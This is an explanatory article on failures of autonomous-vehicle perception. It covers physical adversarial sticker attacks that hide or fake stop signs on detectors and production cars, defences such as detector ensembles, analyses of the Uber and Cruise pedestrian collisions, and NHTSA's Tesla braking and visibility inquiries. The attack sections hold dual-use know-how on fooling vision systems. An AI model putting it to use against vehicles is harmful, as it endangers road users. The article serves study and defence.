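A sign classifier has to name a sign, whereas an object detector can also report nothing. An attacker can therefore hide a sign from a detector by pushing the sign's score below the operating threshold, as with the pedestrian's box in the first section, without making the detector choose another label.

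In another respect, detectors are harder to attack, because they work on the whole image rather than one already cropped to the sign. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos that Eykholt's group had published. Both detected the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

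Lu and colleagues offered several explanations. Cropping and resizing remove most of the variation in scale and viewing angle that a detector must handle. A detector's boxes are seldom exact, so the pattern falls in a slightly different place each time. The attacked classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so fewer pixels had to change. In earlier tests, reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), the same group had found that altered signs fooled a detector only from particular distances and angles.

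These results showed that a pattern made for a classifier may not work on a detector, but they did not show that detectors were safe. Eykholt's group then designed stickers to fool YOLO v2 itself. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that these stickers fooled it in 85% of video frames in a laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. The same stickers also fooled Faster R-CNN, which they were not designed to attack, in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory and 40.2% outdoors.

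One alteration can cause both kinds of error. The stop signs in *NaturalAE* (2020) made two detectors report a sports ball, a vase or a kite, or detect nothing. A braking function that requires the label "stop sign" fails to respond in either case. But if the detector confidently reports a kite at a junction, other software can check the box it outputs, which isn't possible when the detector misses the sign.

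### Three attacks on four production cars

Researchers had previously claimed successful attacks on commercial cars. The attack in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), for example, consistently fooled one car's sign recognition on the road. To find out how widely such attacks work, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025.

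The team chose three hiding attacks that had already worked on models they weren't designed for. One was the sticker method from Eykholt's group, one came from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), and the third was a 2022 method whose developers had reported success against an unnamed car. The team had no access to the cars' software, so it prepared each attack on two public detectors.

Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, with one car doing both. The team tested each of these five functions with six altered signs, making 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times at 8 km/h, in afternoon sunshine on the roof of a car park.

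Only two of the 30 combinations worked, and both succeeded in all three runs. One used the method from Eykholt's group, the other used the method from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Poor copies probably don't explain the difference, because the team's versions did about as well as the originals or better on the detectors used in the original papers.

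The results are quite uncertain because each combination had only three runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. More runs would have extended the tests into different light, which also affects the attacks. The cars also displayed only recognised signs, without scores, so a blank display could mean that the sign's score fell just below a threshold or far below it, or that the software scored another label higher.

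### Remembering a sign

Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for up to 60 seconds and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for three seconds at most. The researchers call the longer storage spatial memorisation, because the car clears the sign only after passing its position.

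With such a memory, one successful detection is enough. A hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds in stretch i with probability xᵢ. Wang and colleagues then estimate the chances of success for the whole approach as

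hiding a real sign: x₁ × x₂ × … × xₘ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − x₁) × (1 − x₂) × … × (1 − xₘ)

If there are five stretches and each attack has a 0.5 probability of success in each stretch, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and showing a false sign succeeds 97% of the time. The researchers applied these formulas to outdoor measurements of printed attacks on academic detectors, averaging over several speeds and memorisation times.

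| Hiding attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, with memory | Other detectors, average over frames | Other detectors, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 method | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Memory has the opposite effect on false signs. The appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* reached an estimated success rate of 87.6% in the white-box tests and 64.2% on other detectors. Adding memory to counter hidden signs therefore makes false ones more dangerous, as does lowering the detector threshold.

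Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the stretches are independent, but the sign carries the same stickers throughout, so an attack that works in one stretch is more likely to work in the next. Hiding the sign is therefore probably easier than the formula suggests. The road results also show that memory is only part of the explanation. The one car without memory resisted all six altered stop signs, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory.

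Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that change one sign into another. The outcome of such an attack would depend on whether a later label replaces the stored one. If the stored label is kept, an attacker has to succeed at long range, where the car first recognises the sign. If later labels replace it, the result for a speed-limit sign depends on the last label assigned before the car reaches the sign.

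### A required confidence before the stopping distance

A car that recognises a stop sign only at the last moment may still drive past it. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, therefore tied confidence to braking. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calculate the stopping distance in metres as

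s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient of the road. At 48.3 km/h (30 mph) and with a reaction time of one second, the car travels 13.4 metres before it starts to brake. Braking takes another 12.4 metres on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.75, and 37.3 metres on wet asphalt with a coefficient of 0.25. The totals are 25.8 and 50.7 metres.

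The team drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at this speed and gave the camera images to five detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. All five were trained on COCO's everyday photographs.

1. Record each detector's confidence in the label "stop sign".
2. Replace any score below 0.20 with zero.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the five scores.
4. Check whether the mean reaches 0.75 before the car is within the stopping distance, and whether it stays there as the car gets closer.

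A mean of 0.75 is a strict requirement. If two detectors miss the sign, the mean cannot exceed 0.6, even if the other three give perfect scores. If one misses it, the other four must average 0.94 to meet the requirement. Vassilev and colleagues chose this level to limit false alarms and do not offer it as a general safety limit.

Their criterion is stricter than the one in the tests on production cars, where the attack failed if the car displayed the stop sign at any time before passing it. In the white-box measurements, the stickers from Eykholt's group hid the sign in nearly every frame between 20 and 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car with memory would eventually detect the sign, but too late for a comfortable stop from 48 km/h unless it had already recognised the sign from beyond 30 metres, where Wang and colleagues did not measure.

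### Altered signs in clear air, low sun and fog

The NIST team ran 972 simulated scenarios to find which conditions mattered most, then 1,056 with more severe weather and more kinds of interference. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun worsened the results most. Many scenarios met the criterion. With an unobstructed sign in clear weather, the mean score passed 0.75 well before the car reached the stopping distance, and the spread of the scores narrowed as the car approached.

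The case studies in the table failed. "Altered" means the researchers changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour. They took their graffiti and patches from published work, including the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), and do not report optimising any alteration against the five detectors. The altered signs are therefore closer to vandalism than to the tailored stickers of Eykholt's group. All cases use the dry stopping distance, which the team set at 25.55 metres.

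| Condition | Mean score at 25.55 m | Mean stays above 0.75 from |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign, clear weather | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, low sun ahead | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Parked ambulance in front, clear weather | about 0 | about 13.5 m |
| Parked ambulance in front, rain at night | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Tree in front, heavy rain, fog, dusk | 0.70 | about 8 m |

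In clear weather, the altered sign's mean score fell, rose and fell again as the car came closer. It was about 0.65 from 43.5 to 34.5 metres, fell to 0.15 at 31.5 metres, climbed to 0.70 at 22.5 metres and dropped to 0.42 at 16.5 metres. With a threshold of 0.5 on the mean, the system would have detected the sign, lost it, detected it again and lost it again within about two seconds.

Low sun made little difference. The mean was again 0.40 at the stopping distance, rose to 0.82 at 19.5 metres and fell back to 0.40 at 16.5 metres. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this failure partly to glare, but they had set the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, as they did for night in their other scenarios, so poor light may be a better description.

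Fog had a much larger effect at long range. The mean score stayed near 0.02 until the car was within the stopping distance. (Any score that meets the cut-off adds at least 0.04 to the mean of five, so 0.02 is probably a rough reading from a graph.) The case studies include no unaltered sign in the same fog, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the alteration. Closer in, the altered sign passed 0.75 sooner in fog than in clear weather. Each result comes from a single simulated approach, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

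The alterations lowered the score for the right label and made it unsteady. None of these results resembles the panda image, which received a wrong label with a confidence of 0.993. One reason may be that COCO has no label for a speed-limit sign, so these detectors could not mistake a stop sign for one, whereas LISA-CNN could choose among 17 signs. Another may be that the alterations were not optimised to raise the score of any particular wrong label. A rule that flags only confident wrong labels would miss this kind of failure, and a high confidence threshold makes it worse.

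Memory could help in some cases. A car that stored a sign as soon as the mean reached 0.6 would have registered the altered sign at more than 40 metres in clear weather and with the low sun, so the later drops would not matter. In fog, or with an ambulance in the way, it would have had nothing to store until it was too close. On a wet road even 43.5 metres is too late, because the car would already be 7 metres inside its stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry stopping distance for their rainy scenarios too, so those results are more favourable than they should be.

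The simulated weather is simplified and the images lack motion blur, so the team also made two runs in a real car, driven by a human, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 16 km/h the mean rose above 0.75 at about 28 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres before recovering. At 40 km/h it stayed at zero until the car was within the stopping distance of about 19 metres, and reached 0.75 at about 13 metres. The sudden drop at the lower speed resembles those seen with the altered sign, although this sign was unaltered.

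### Weak scores set to zero

Replacing scores below 0.20 with zero keeps weak, mostly false boxes out of the mean. But if five detectors all score the sign at 0.19, the mean and spread are both zero, as they would be if there were no sign. Five weak detections in the same place are some evidence that a sign is there, particularly if they persist over several frames.

Replacing scores below the cut-off with zero can also create apparent disagreement when the scores are close to the cut-off. If two detectors score the sign at 0.21 and three at 0.19, the mean is 0.198 and the standard deviation is only 0.01. After the replacement, the scores are 0.21, 0.21, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard deviation is ten times larger even though the detectors' original scores were almost identical.

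The method also discards wrong labels, because it records only the score for "stop sign". A detector that is 90% confident it sees a kite is recorded as a zero, the same as one that finds nothing. The NIST experiments therefore can't show how many of the low means came from missed signs and how many from confident mistakes. Recording the winning label and its raw score alongside the mean would distinguish the two with almost no extra work.

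### Disagreement among models

Vassilev and colleagues use the standard deviation as a rough measure of uncertainty. It was large for the altered sign in clear weather, the sign behind the ambulance, and the sign behind the tree in rain. In these experiments, a large standard deviation indicated difficult conditions but did not distinguish an attack from weather or an obstruction.

Agreement between detectors doesn't guarantee safety either. When the altered sign's mean fell to 0.15 in clear weather, the spread narrowed because the detectors all gave it little or no confidence. In the real run at 40 km/h, all of them gave it zero. Vassilev and colleagues rightly treat a low mean with a narrow spread as a failure of the whole system, but they knew that a sign was there. An empty verge also produces a low mean and a narrow spread, so on the road these two values alone can't show that the detectors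 have missed a sign.

*Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a set of classifiers trained to agree on clean images and disagree on randomly altered ones. When disagreement is high, the system rejects the image as adversarial or as an outlier. It does not distinguish between the two, so a rejected stop sign could have been altered by an attacker or covered by snow.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, use disagreement for the narrower purpose of recovering signs that an attack has suppressed. An attacked sign and a false box on an empty background can both have low scores, so lowering the threshold to recover the sign also lets in the false box. For each frame, their system generates several variants of a detector that are trained to respond differently to unfamiliar patterns. If an attack suppresses the sign in some variants, others may still detect it.

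Suppose five variants score an attacked sign at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.80, and all five score a false box at 0.36. Both sets of scores average 0.36, but their standard deviations are 0.32 and 0. The spread can therefore be used to distinguish the sign from the false box, which is what Wu and colleagues want. A half-hidden sign in fog might produce the same five scores as the attacked one, so the spread would help recover the sign but wouldn't show why it was hard to see.

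An attacker who can design a pattern against all the models at once may also remove the disagreement between them. Wu and colleagues try to prevent this by drawing new random detector variants for every frame, so that even an attacker who knows the whole design does not know which detectors the car will use. The NIST study did not test this kind of attack, because its alterations were not tuned to make the five detectors agree.

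Running many variants is slow. On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, one detector processed 66.9 frames per second, while ten generated variants processed 5.4. At 5.4 frames per second, a car travelling at 48 km/h covers 2.5 metres between frames. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second mode, in which a tracker monitors the output of a single detector and switches on the others when an object suddenly disappears. The pedestrian in front of the real stop sign would probably have triggered this too. That is acceptable if the car responds only by running more detectors, but if it logged every such disappearance as an attack, this entry would be wrong.

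## The Uber and Cruise pedestrian collisions

Investigators traced, moment by moment, what the perception software did in two collisions between automated cars and pedestrians, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. Neither involved an attack. Both cars had sensed the pedestrian several seconds before hitting her, so neither collision was simply a failure to detect.

### Labels and predicted paths in Tempe

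On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving software, a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The details come from the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

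Uber's software labeled each tracked object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. Most labels came with an assumed goal for the object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions (its tracking history), and changed the car's course only if that path crossed the car's. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history.

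| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
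| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car hit her at 63 km/h (39 mph). It had slowed a little, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

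An invented example shows the effect of losing the history. Suppose a person is 7 metres to the side of the car's lane and walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. From two positions half a second apart, the software can calculate her speed and predict that she will enter the lane in 5 seconds. If the label changes and the software drops the earlier position, it can't calculate her speed, so it predicts that she will stay where she is. If the label changes every half second, the software never has two positions to compare and never predicts that she will enter the lane.

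Keeping the history would not have been enough, because the software also predicted the pedestrian's goals wrongly. Whenever her label stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane to the left, as a car or a cyclist would. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer round her on the right. She was walking from left to right, into the space the car planned to use, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. Even then, the software detected the danger from her position, because it had never predicted that she would cross.

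According to the NTSB, the software never labelled her a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. This better explains why the software gave her no goal than why it never labelled her a pedestrian, because the same report describes the software labelling people as pedestrians away from crosswalks. It gave those people no goal, but could predict from their measured speed that they would cross, as long as the label stayed the same.

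Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. The new version labelled the pedestrian correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before that impact. Uber ran this test itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the history contributed.

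### One second without braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration increases) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it first held back its braking for one second, which was called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second but got no warning that the suppression had begun.

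If the danger remained when the suppression ended, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, instead of braking hard to make the collision less severe. In Tempe, the suppression began 1.2 seconds before the impact and ended at 0.2 seconds, when the alert sounded. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car perform extreme manoeuvres.

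The delay itself probably cost less than it seems to have done. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so immediate braking within the limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that higher limit, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. (These estimates use the recorded speeds and assume that the brakes respond at once.)

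The seconds before that mattered more, because moderate braking could still have prevented the collision. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away. A deceleration of 3 m/s², less than half the emergency limit, would have stopped it within 73 metres.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have helped, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The braking system activated 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the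 other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In effect, Uber's software abstained and left the decision to a person, as a selective classifier may do, but it didn't alert her until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

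### Why seconds of detections did not lead to braking

Each of these design choices guards against a plausible kind of false alarm. It is reasonable to ignore an unknown object until it is in the car's way, because a car that braked for every unknown object near its lane would keep stopping for signposts and rubbish. Discarding an object's history when its label changes avoids mixing up the movements of two different objects. Waiting one second before reacting filters out hazards that appear only briefly.

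In Tempe, these precautions took effect one after another. The software kept resetting her predicted path, so it detected no conflict with the car's path that would have required slowing down. By the time it detected one, it was too late for gentle braking, which made the situation an emergency and triggered the one-second delay. The software had already been detecting something there for 4.4 seconds, but as far as the report shows, this did not shorten the delay.

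Yet a detection that lasts that long is good evidence that the object is real. If a false detection had a 20% chance of disappearing in each tenth of a second, only about one in 18,000 would last for 4.4 seconds. Some false detections, such as those caused by a shadow that stays in view, last much longer than this calculation suggests, and the software also has to recognise that all the detections belong to the same object. But a design that kept this evidence when the label changed could have slowed the car gently while the label was still in doubt. Gentle braking also does little harm if the alarm is false, which eases the earlier trade-off between misses and false alarms.

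After removing the suppression, Uber reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop at the time, so this is weak evidence of how the new version would have behaved at 70 km/h.

### A pedestrian thrown into the lane in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The driverless car hit her, stopped for a moment and then dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that is mainly about what the company told regulators. The findings on perception come from an attached technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

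Cruise hired both firms and withheld parts of the analysis as confidential business information. In a commentary on the report, Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the technical analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The table lists the main events in Exponent's timeline, timed from when the driverless car touched the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
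| −38.3 | Lidar detects her, and the software correctly labels her a pedestrian |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h; the Cruise car, in the next lane, is doing 28 km/h |
| −1.9 to −0.3 | The software labels and tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 30 km/h |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
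| +1.8 | It stops for less than 0.1 seconds, then moves off |
| +5.8 | It registers a fault from a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest |

The Cruise software correctly labelled and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before the Nissan hit her. It checked whether either would enter the car's path, but not what might happen if they hit each other. Exponent lists this as a contributing factor, though it doubts that the car's first impact with her was avoidable. To avoid her, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when she landed in its lane. Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Starting to brake between 0.78 and 0.25 seconds before contact might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent didn't calculate by how much.

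After the impact, the software's collision detector used the latest tracking data on the pedestrian's position to work out which part of the car had hit her. She was lying close in front of the car, mostly hidden from the lidar units that the detector relied on. The lidar detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the software inferred a side impact.

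A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software responded to a side impact by trying to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't classify the spot as a stopping place. The car drove on at up to 12 km/h with the pedestrian underneath.

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to the left-hand wide-angle camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither labelled nor tracked them. The car's left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software ordered an immediate stop because it treated the mismatch as a fault in the car. Nothing in Exponent's account suggests that the software ever recognised a person under the car. According to the analysis, an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and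 would not have driven on without checking.

### Unused uncertainty and a wrong conclusion

The Tempe collision is the clearer case of a system failing to use its own uncertainty. The label changed at least five times, not counting the switches between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, which showed that the software had not settled what the object was. Each change deleted the evidence that the pedestrian was moving, instead of making the car more cautious. In San Francisco, the main failure was that the software wrongly inferred a side impact and carried out the response designed for one.

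The two cars also treated unknown objects in opposite ways.

| | Uber, Tempe | Cruise, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | 5.6 seconds before impact | 38.3 seconds before impact |
| Labels | Vehicle, bicycle, other | Pedestrian, then intermittent |
| Treatment of an unknown object | Stationary, no goal | After a collision, the same as a pedestrian |
| Most harmful error | Predicted path | Location of the impact |
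| Speed at impact | 63 km/h | 30 km/h |

Cruise's rule was safer. When the software chose its response to a collision, it treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person. Exponent found that the intermittent labels therefore did not contribute to the dragging, but the inaccurate position did. A cautious rule for uncertain labels gives no protection if the software treats an uncertain position as certain.

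The two cases partly overlap. Uber's software also acted on wrong conclusions, repeatedly predicting that the pedestrian was stationary or would stay in the next lane. And the Cruise software had some evidence against a side impact. A quarter of a second before contact, it started braking because it had detected something in the space in front of the car. It is unclear from the published analysis whether the collision detector had access to that information. If it did, the conflict between an obstacle ahead and an impact from the side would have been a good reason for the car to stay where it was. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, pulling over is the better choice only when the software's confidence that nobody is in the way or under the car is above 99.9%.

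Neither investigation published confidence scores. The changing labels in the Tempe record are a sign of uncertainty, but they don't show whether the wrong labels were confident misclassifications or low-confidence errors. A classifier that switches between "vehicle" and "other" might give each label 0.5, or it might give 0.95 to whichever label it assigns. The public version of Exponent's analysis gives no probability for the side impact and doesn't specify whether the tracker passed on any estimate of how far off the pedestrian's position might be.

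### Unexpected braking in Tesla cars

Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, 25 times from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed needless braking, but a driver can easily hit a car ahead that brakes for no apparent reason.

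The largest official inquiry into needless braking discussed here began on 16 February 2022, when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) started investigating about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers had reported that the cars slowed suddenly, with nothing ahead in their lane, while cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance systems was on. The complaints did not concern automatic emergency braking, a separate system that gives visible and audible warnings. NHTSA closed the inquiry with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), dated 29 June, which reports 1,182 complaints to the agency and a total of 25,900 incidents after adding Tesla's records and removing duplicates.

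Typically, a car travelling at motorway speed slowed by 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds. Those figures put the average deceleration between 1.5 m/s², which is mild, and 8.9 m/s², which is above the limit Uber had set for its test cars. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and didn't come to a complete stop, and the agency identified no collisions.

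The closing document gives no root cause. Many complaints described sunny weather with shadows on the road, and some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. Both are consistent with a system that mistakes shadows for obstacles and has no radar to check the cameras against. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the document doesn't include what the software detected or with what confidence. The software could also have detected a real vehicle in another lane and wrongly predicted that it would move into the car's path.

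In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at needless braking. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but complaint counts are a poor measure of how often cars brake needlessly. NHTSA observed that complaints had coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage, so some of the decline may reflect less publicity. Drivers may also have grown used to the problem and stopped reporting it. The document gives no rate per kilometre driven that could show whether needless braking became less common.

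It also does not examine whether the changes that reduced needless braking made the cars more likely to miss real obstacles. NHTSA closed the braking case because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists. A separate NHTSA inquiry, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), concerned Teslas.

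## Monitors for degraded perception and the Tesla investigation

The visibility inquiry concerns Tesla's monitor for degraded perception, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. Such a monitor checks the camera's view as a whole, and slows the car or alerts the driver when the view is too poor to rely on. A confidence threshold is a different safeguard. It uses the confidence score for a single answer, which can't show that a camera is missing most of the road.

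### Judging the view as a whole

If fog hides a lorry completely, the object detector outputs no box for it, so the threshold has nothing to accept or reject. A monitor can still issue a warning because it detects the fog rather than the lorry. Faint lane markings, low contrast or a large overexposed patch are signs that the camera could be missing something.

The monitor is typically also a classifier with its own threshold, so it can make both kinds of error. It may give a washed-out image a score of 0.4 for "degraded" when an alert requires 0.5, or it may confidently misclassify the view as clear. A lower threshold catches more degraded views but also produces alerts on ordinary evenings, and drivers learn to ignore the alerts.

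The alert also has to come early. Suppose a car is travelling at 105 km/h, the driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up and react, and the brakes then slow the car at 6 m/s². The car travels 73 metres before braking starts and another 71 metres before it stops, a total of 144 metres. If fog limits the view to 100 metres, an alert issued only when a stationary vehicle becomes visible comes too late. The monitor has to respond to the fog itself, by warning the driver in advance or by slowing the car to about 82 km/h, the highest speed from which this driver could stop within 100 metres.

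### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. Tesla introduced its degradation detection system when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021.

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. One of the four cars, a 2021 Model Y, killed a pedestrian. The other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

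By 18 March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, with one death and one other injury. NHTSA closed the evaluation that day and replaced it with an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes such an analysis as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. The alleged defect had also narrowed. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, and in 2026 it was a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

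In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system missed the degradation or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or had never detected it. The monitor therefore failed at the same time as the object detector, whose failures it is meant to catch.

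The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the degradation detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla claimed no benefit for the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and had concerns about both the original and updated systems. The engineering analysis will also examine six more recent incidents that NHTSA considers potentially related.

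The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The count also can't be converted to a crash rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drive with FSD in fog or glare. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility.

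### The information request of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests about visibility in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency announced the end of the braking inquiry the same day. The requests cover much of what an outsider would need to judge the monitor.

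- For every alert to the driver, Tesla must give the confidence value that triggers it.
- For two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it must give the threshold, the numbers of correct and false alarms and of missed and correctly ignored cases, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust.
- It must also give the time from when an obscured area first comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from there to the alert and to any handover of control.

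Another request concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public. False alarms annoy drivers less when the alert is quieter, but a driver who is looking away may miss the alert and not act, even when the monitor has detected fog in time.

The agency also wants to know which updates since April 2023 reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates led to more missed detections, which the braking inquiry did not examine.

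Tesla has kept most of its detailed answers out of public view. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a response that Tesla asked to keep entirely confidential, so no public version exists. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the investigation's web page had 55 documents, nearly all either completely redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction.

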